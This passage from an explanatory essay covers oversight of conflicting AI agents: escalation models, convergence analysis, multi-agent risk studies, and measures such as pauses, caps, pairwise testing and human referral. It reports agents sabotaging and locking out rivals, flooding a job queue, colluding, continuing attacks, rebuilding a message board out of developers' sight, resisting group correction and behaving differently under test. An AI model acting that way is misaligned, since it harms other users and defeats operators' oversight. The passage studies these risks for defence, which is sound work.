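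The staff should then test the forecast on exchanges later than those used to estimate it. A simple baseline predicts that each agent will repeat its last act. If the reaction-only forecast has a larger average error than this baseline, the staff are better off without the forecast. In the example, the two predictions are nearly the same, because a loop gain of 0.99 means that each agent's next act will be 1% milder than its last. If the test period had no deadlines, passing the test would be little evidence that the forecast works in a week with one.

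### Where two stubborn agents settle

A loop gain below one implies that a disturbance will die out, but the agents may keep working against each other afterwards. *Convergence Dynamics of Agent-to-Agent Interactions with Misaligned Objectives* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and Earle, 2025) analyses two agents that take turns correcting a shared result, each towards its own target.

In the simplest version, the result is a single number, such as the repository's time limit. Agent A wants 30 seconds and moves the limit a tenth of the way there on each turn. Agent B wants 60 and moves it a fifth of the way. If the limit is x before A's turn, then

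after A's turn: 0.9x + 3

after B's turn: 0.8(0.9x + 3) + 12 = 0.72x + 14.4

Each round shrinks any disturbance to 0.72 of its previous size. This factor depends only on the two fractions, so an observer can predict that the limit will settle without knowing either target. The observer also needs the targets to calculate where it settles. Solving x = 0.72x + 14.4 gives a limit of 51.4 seconds after B's turn, which A's turn then lowers to 49.3.

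Neither agent reaches its target, though B gets closer because it corrects more strongly. The edits never stop, since A keeps taking off 2.1 seconds and B keeps adding them back. If each agent moved the limit all the way to its target, as the agents in the repository did at first, the limit would alternate between 30 and 60 seconds forever. This also counts as settling in the model, because the limit each agent leaves after its turn no longer changes.

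In the full model, the shared result is the list of weights in a linear regression, a formula that predicts one quantity from several others. The agents take turns, and each changes the weights slightly in the direction that most quickly reduces the prediction error on its own example data. Cosentino and colleagues prove that the process settles whatever the targets are, as long as the data determine a unique target for each agent and the steps are not too large. Each agent ends up furthest from its target in the directions where the other corrects more strongly. Someone who knows both targets and both sets of data can calculate the final result before the agents start, without observing any reactions.

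An observer who knows the form of the agents' rule can work out their targets from the log. If the limit starts at 60, A's first two turns change it from 60 to 57 and from 57.6 to 54.84. From these changes, the observer can calculate that A moves the limit a tenth of the way towards 30 each turn. Cosentino and colleagues use the same idea to design a helper agent, which works out the other agent's target from its latest turn and moves the shared result straight to it. Both inferences are possible because the model specifies how an agent pursues its target. Mindermann and Armstrong showed that an observer can't learn this from behaviour alone.

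Cosentino and colleagues checked the theory with small networks trained to make such corrections, and with GPT-5-mini. The results matched the theory, but the GPT-5-mini test is weak evidence about how language models treat each other. The prompt contained the correction formula and all the numbers, so the model only had to do the arithmetic. They also used GPT-5-mini only in a case designed so that one agent reaches its target and the other does not. Neither agent had a way to lock the other out, which some Claude agents did when they shared a server.

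### What tests of single agents miss

The staff may still need these measurements even if they admit only agents that have passed their developers' safety tests. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers build and test their systems in isolation, although the systems will soon interact. It argues that even capable agents that faithfully serve their users, and have very similar objectives, can produce disastrous outcomes together.

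In one experiment, researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers move to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they move to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Both had the same objective, and each followed a rule that works when everyone else follows it. The failure is unsurprising because the researchers chose incompatible rules, and it did not involve retaliation. Still, testing each copy only with others trained on the same rules would probably not have revealed the problem.

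Anderson draws similar conclusions from security incidents in the year to August 2026. In one, agents reasoned that they should continue an attack because other agents were already carrying it out. A test of one agent alone would not show this reaction, because the agent would have no others to imitate. In another incident, people split a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces and gave them to different agents, and the developer's monitoring failed to stop it. A severity score could fail in the same way if staff score each agent's acts separately and never add up the scores.

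Anderson calls some of his claims speculative. The developer had turned off its monitoring for the tests that led to the attack, and the agents that found each other may already have been looking for ways to cheat. The Cooperative AI Foundation published his essay and the report by Hammond and colleagues, and it funded SIPRI's essay on interacting agents, so the three sources agree but are not independent.

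### Limits, pauses and tests in pairs

The staff can restrain the agents without knowing either one's objective. The table shows how several measures would affect the escalating pair described at the start, where each agent replies with 1.2 times the damage it suffers. The results assume that the agents do not change their behaviour in response to the measure.

| Measure | Loop gain | B's fifth reply, in hours of work destroyed |
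|---|---|---|
| None | 1.44 | 51.6 |
| Block one reply in three at random | 0.64 | 1.3 on average |
| Cap each reply at 15 hours | 1.44 until the cap | 15 |
| Make each agent wait an hour before replying | 1.44 | 51.6, nine hours after the first act |
| Pause for a day once an act exceeds 20 hours | 1.44 | 51.6, a day later |

Of these measures, only blocking replies makes this conflict die out. A cap stops the growth, but damage continues at 15 hours per act. Waiting and pausing only delay the same outcome, unless somebody uses the time to change something.

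The assumption that the agents won't react to the measure may well be false. An agent whose reply fails may try again or look for another route. Restrictions can even start a contest, as when Anthropic's agents flooded a job queue because bandwidth was scarce. If staff undo an agent's damage, that agent may blame the other agent for reversing its work, so staff should make clear that they made the change.

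A pause is useful when the loop gain is uncertain, because staff can trigger it by severity instead. With estimated strengths of 0.9 and 1.1 and an opening act of ten hours, no act should exceed 11 hours if the estimates are right. Pausing at a threshold of 20 hours would therefore rarely interrupt a conflict that was going to fade, but would catch one that was growing. Hammond and colleagues suggest such pauses, along with returning agents to an earlier strategy and limiting how many can interact, but report no tests of these measures on language-model agents.

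The main precedent for pausing agents comes from finance. On 6 May 2010, the American stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that high-frequency trading programs contributed to the crash but did not cause it. Trading was temporarily halted, and markets now have circuit breakers that automatically stop it when prices move too sharply. We can't tell from a single crash what would have happened without the halt. Trading programs also have no reason to resist a halt, whereas an agent trying to finish a task might. Anderson cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that a group of agents can fail to accept human correction even when each agent accepts it individually. The staff should therefore test a pause on the whole group.

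Testing agents in pairs before deployment can give better estimates than the log. In a copy of the repository, the staff can have a program destroy one, five or ten hours of an agent's work, chosen at random, and measure each reply. Because the amounts are random, no outside event can explain a link between them and the replies. The staff can then test the agents against each other, which would reveal a clash like the one between the two drivers. Payne's simulated nuclear crises also suggest that it matters which models meet.

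The staff could probably test all 55 pairings of ten agents, counting each agent paired with a copy of itself. But tests of pairs can miss conflicts that arise only in larger groups, and ten agents make 120 groups of three different agents. Agents may also behave differently if they realise they are being tested. To check for this, Hammond and colleagues propose scenarios that suggest to an agent that nobody is watching. They also call for studies of how well test results match behaviour in real deployments. If a developer trains its agents to score well on such tests, the agents may learn to do damage that the score does not capture, a risk Anderson raises about automated monitors in general.

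Testing agents from different developers together is harder to arrange. SIPRI found no framework that required or even enabled developers to test their agents against each other's, and it proposed neutral test environments. Hammond and colleagues expect commercial secrecy to be an obstacle. An operator that hosts agents from several companies could run some of these tests itself, but the results would become less reliable whenever an owner changed an agent's prompt or model.

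### Declared tasks, messages and referral to a human

The staff could instead require each owner to declare its agent's task. Declarations would have exposed the clash between Anthropic's agents in advance and might have prevented some of the sabotage, but Anthropic reports no runs that tested this.

An owner can lie in a declaration, and even an honest owner won't list objectives that the agent learned in training. The staff can still check the declaration against the agent's behavior. If an owner declares that its agent's only objective is to keep a time limit at 30 seconds, and the agent then follows its rival to another directory, the declaration is false or incomplete.

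A shared channel would let the agents explain themselves. Lorè and colleagues tested the effect of cheap talk, meaning non-binding messages that don't directly affect the payoffs. They used four small open-weight models and four two-player games, including the prisoner's dilemma. Six versions of the prompt presented each game in a different setting, such as business or international relations. For each combination of model, game and prompt, 100 pairs played ten rounds without messages and 100 played ten rounds with them, making 19,200 games in total. In the games with messages, each player wrote one sentence before every round and saw the other's sentence before choosing a move.

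Players changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. Play became significantly steadier in 71 of the 96 combinations and less steady in five, all of which presented the game as a social or team situation. Both players also chose the cooperative action more often, by 26 to 30 percentage points depending on the game.

This is encouraging but provides little evidence about escalation, because two players who defect in every round count as perfectly steady. The average also depends heavily on two models, Qwen 2.5 and Granite 3.3. Without messages, these switched actions more than 90% of the time, mostly by alternating every round. Messages reduced their switching by 83.2 and 73.5 percentage points, compared with 14.5 for Gemma 2 and 8.3 for Falcon 3. Lorè and colleagues caution that the results may not extend to larger models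 or longer games.

The messages may have worked by some means other than revealing intentions. When Lorè and colleagues replayed Qwen's decisions and varied the message it received, its partner's real message reduced expected switching by 12.9 points compared with no message, and irrelevant text reduced it by 7.4. In Chupilkin's games, first-period wars also became rarer, before any agent could have read a message. A channel could therefore make some agents less likely to escalate even if the staff can't learn anything about their objectives from what they write.

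Agents can also use a channel to collude, as Anthropic's sellers did. The staff should be able to read the channel but can't assume it is the only one. In one incident Anderson describes, agents built their own message board and rebuilt it after the developer unknowingly deleted it.

An operator can learn the agents' objectives most directly by referring the conflict to a human, who can ask both owners what they want. SIPRI says developers already use circuit breakers that call for human intervention when an agent crosses a threshold, though mostly to control risks from individual agents. Some of the Claude agents requested human intervention themselves. Neither SIPRI nor Hammond and colleagues report a test of how well referral stops a conflict between language-model agents.

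Referring an escalating pair to a person probably works only if the operator also pauses the pair. If the agents complete one exchange a minute, their acts become 38 times as severe in ten minutes, so a person who takes that long to respond would be too late. The operator can pause the agents without knowing their objectives, and the pause gives the person time to find out what they are.

Having a person in charge doesn't guarantee a better decision. Hammond and colleagues describe how, during the 2003 Iraq war, an automated American missile-defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. The operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it. Staff who receive many false alarms may make the opposite mistake and let the agents resume without contacting either owner.
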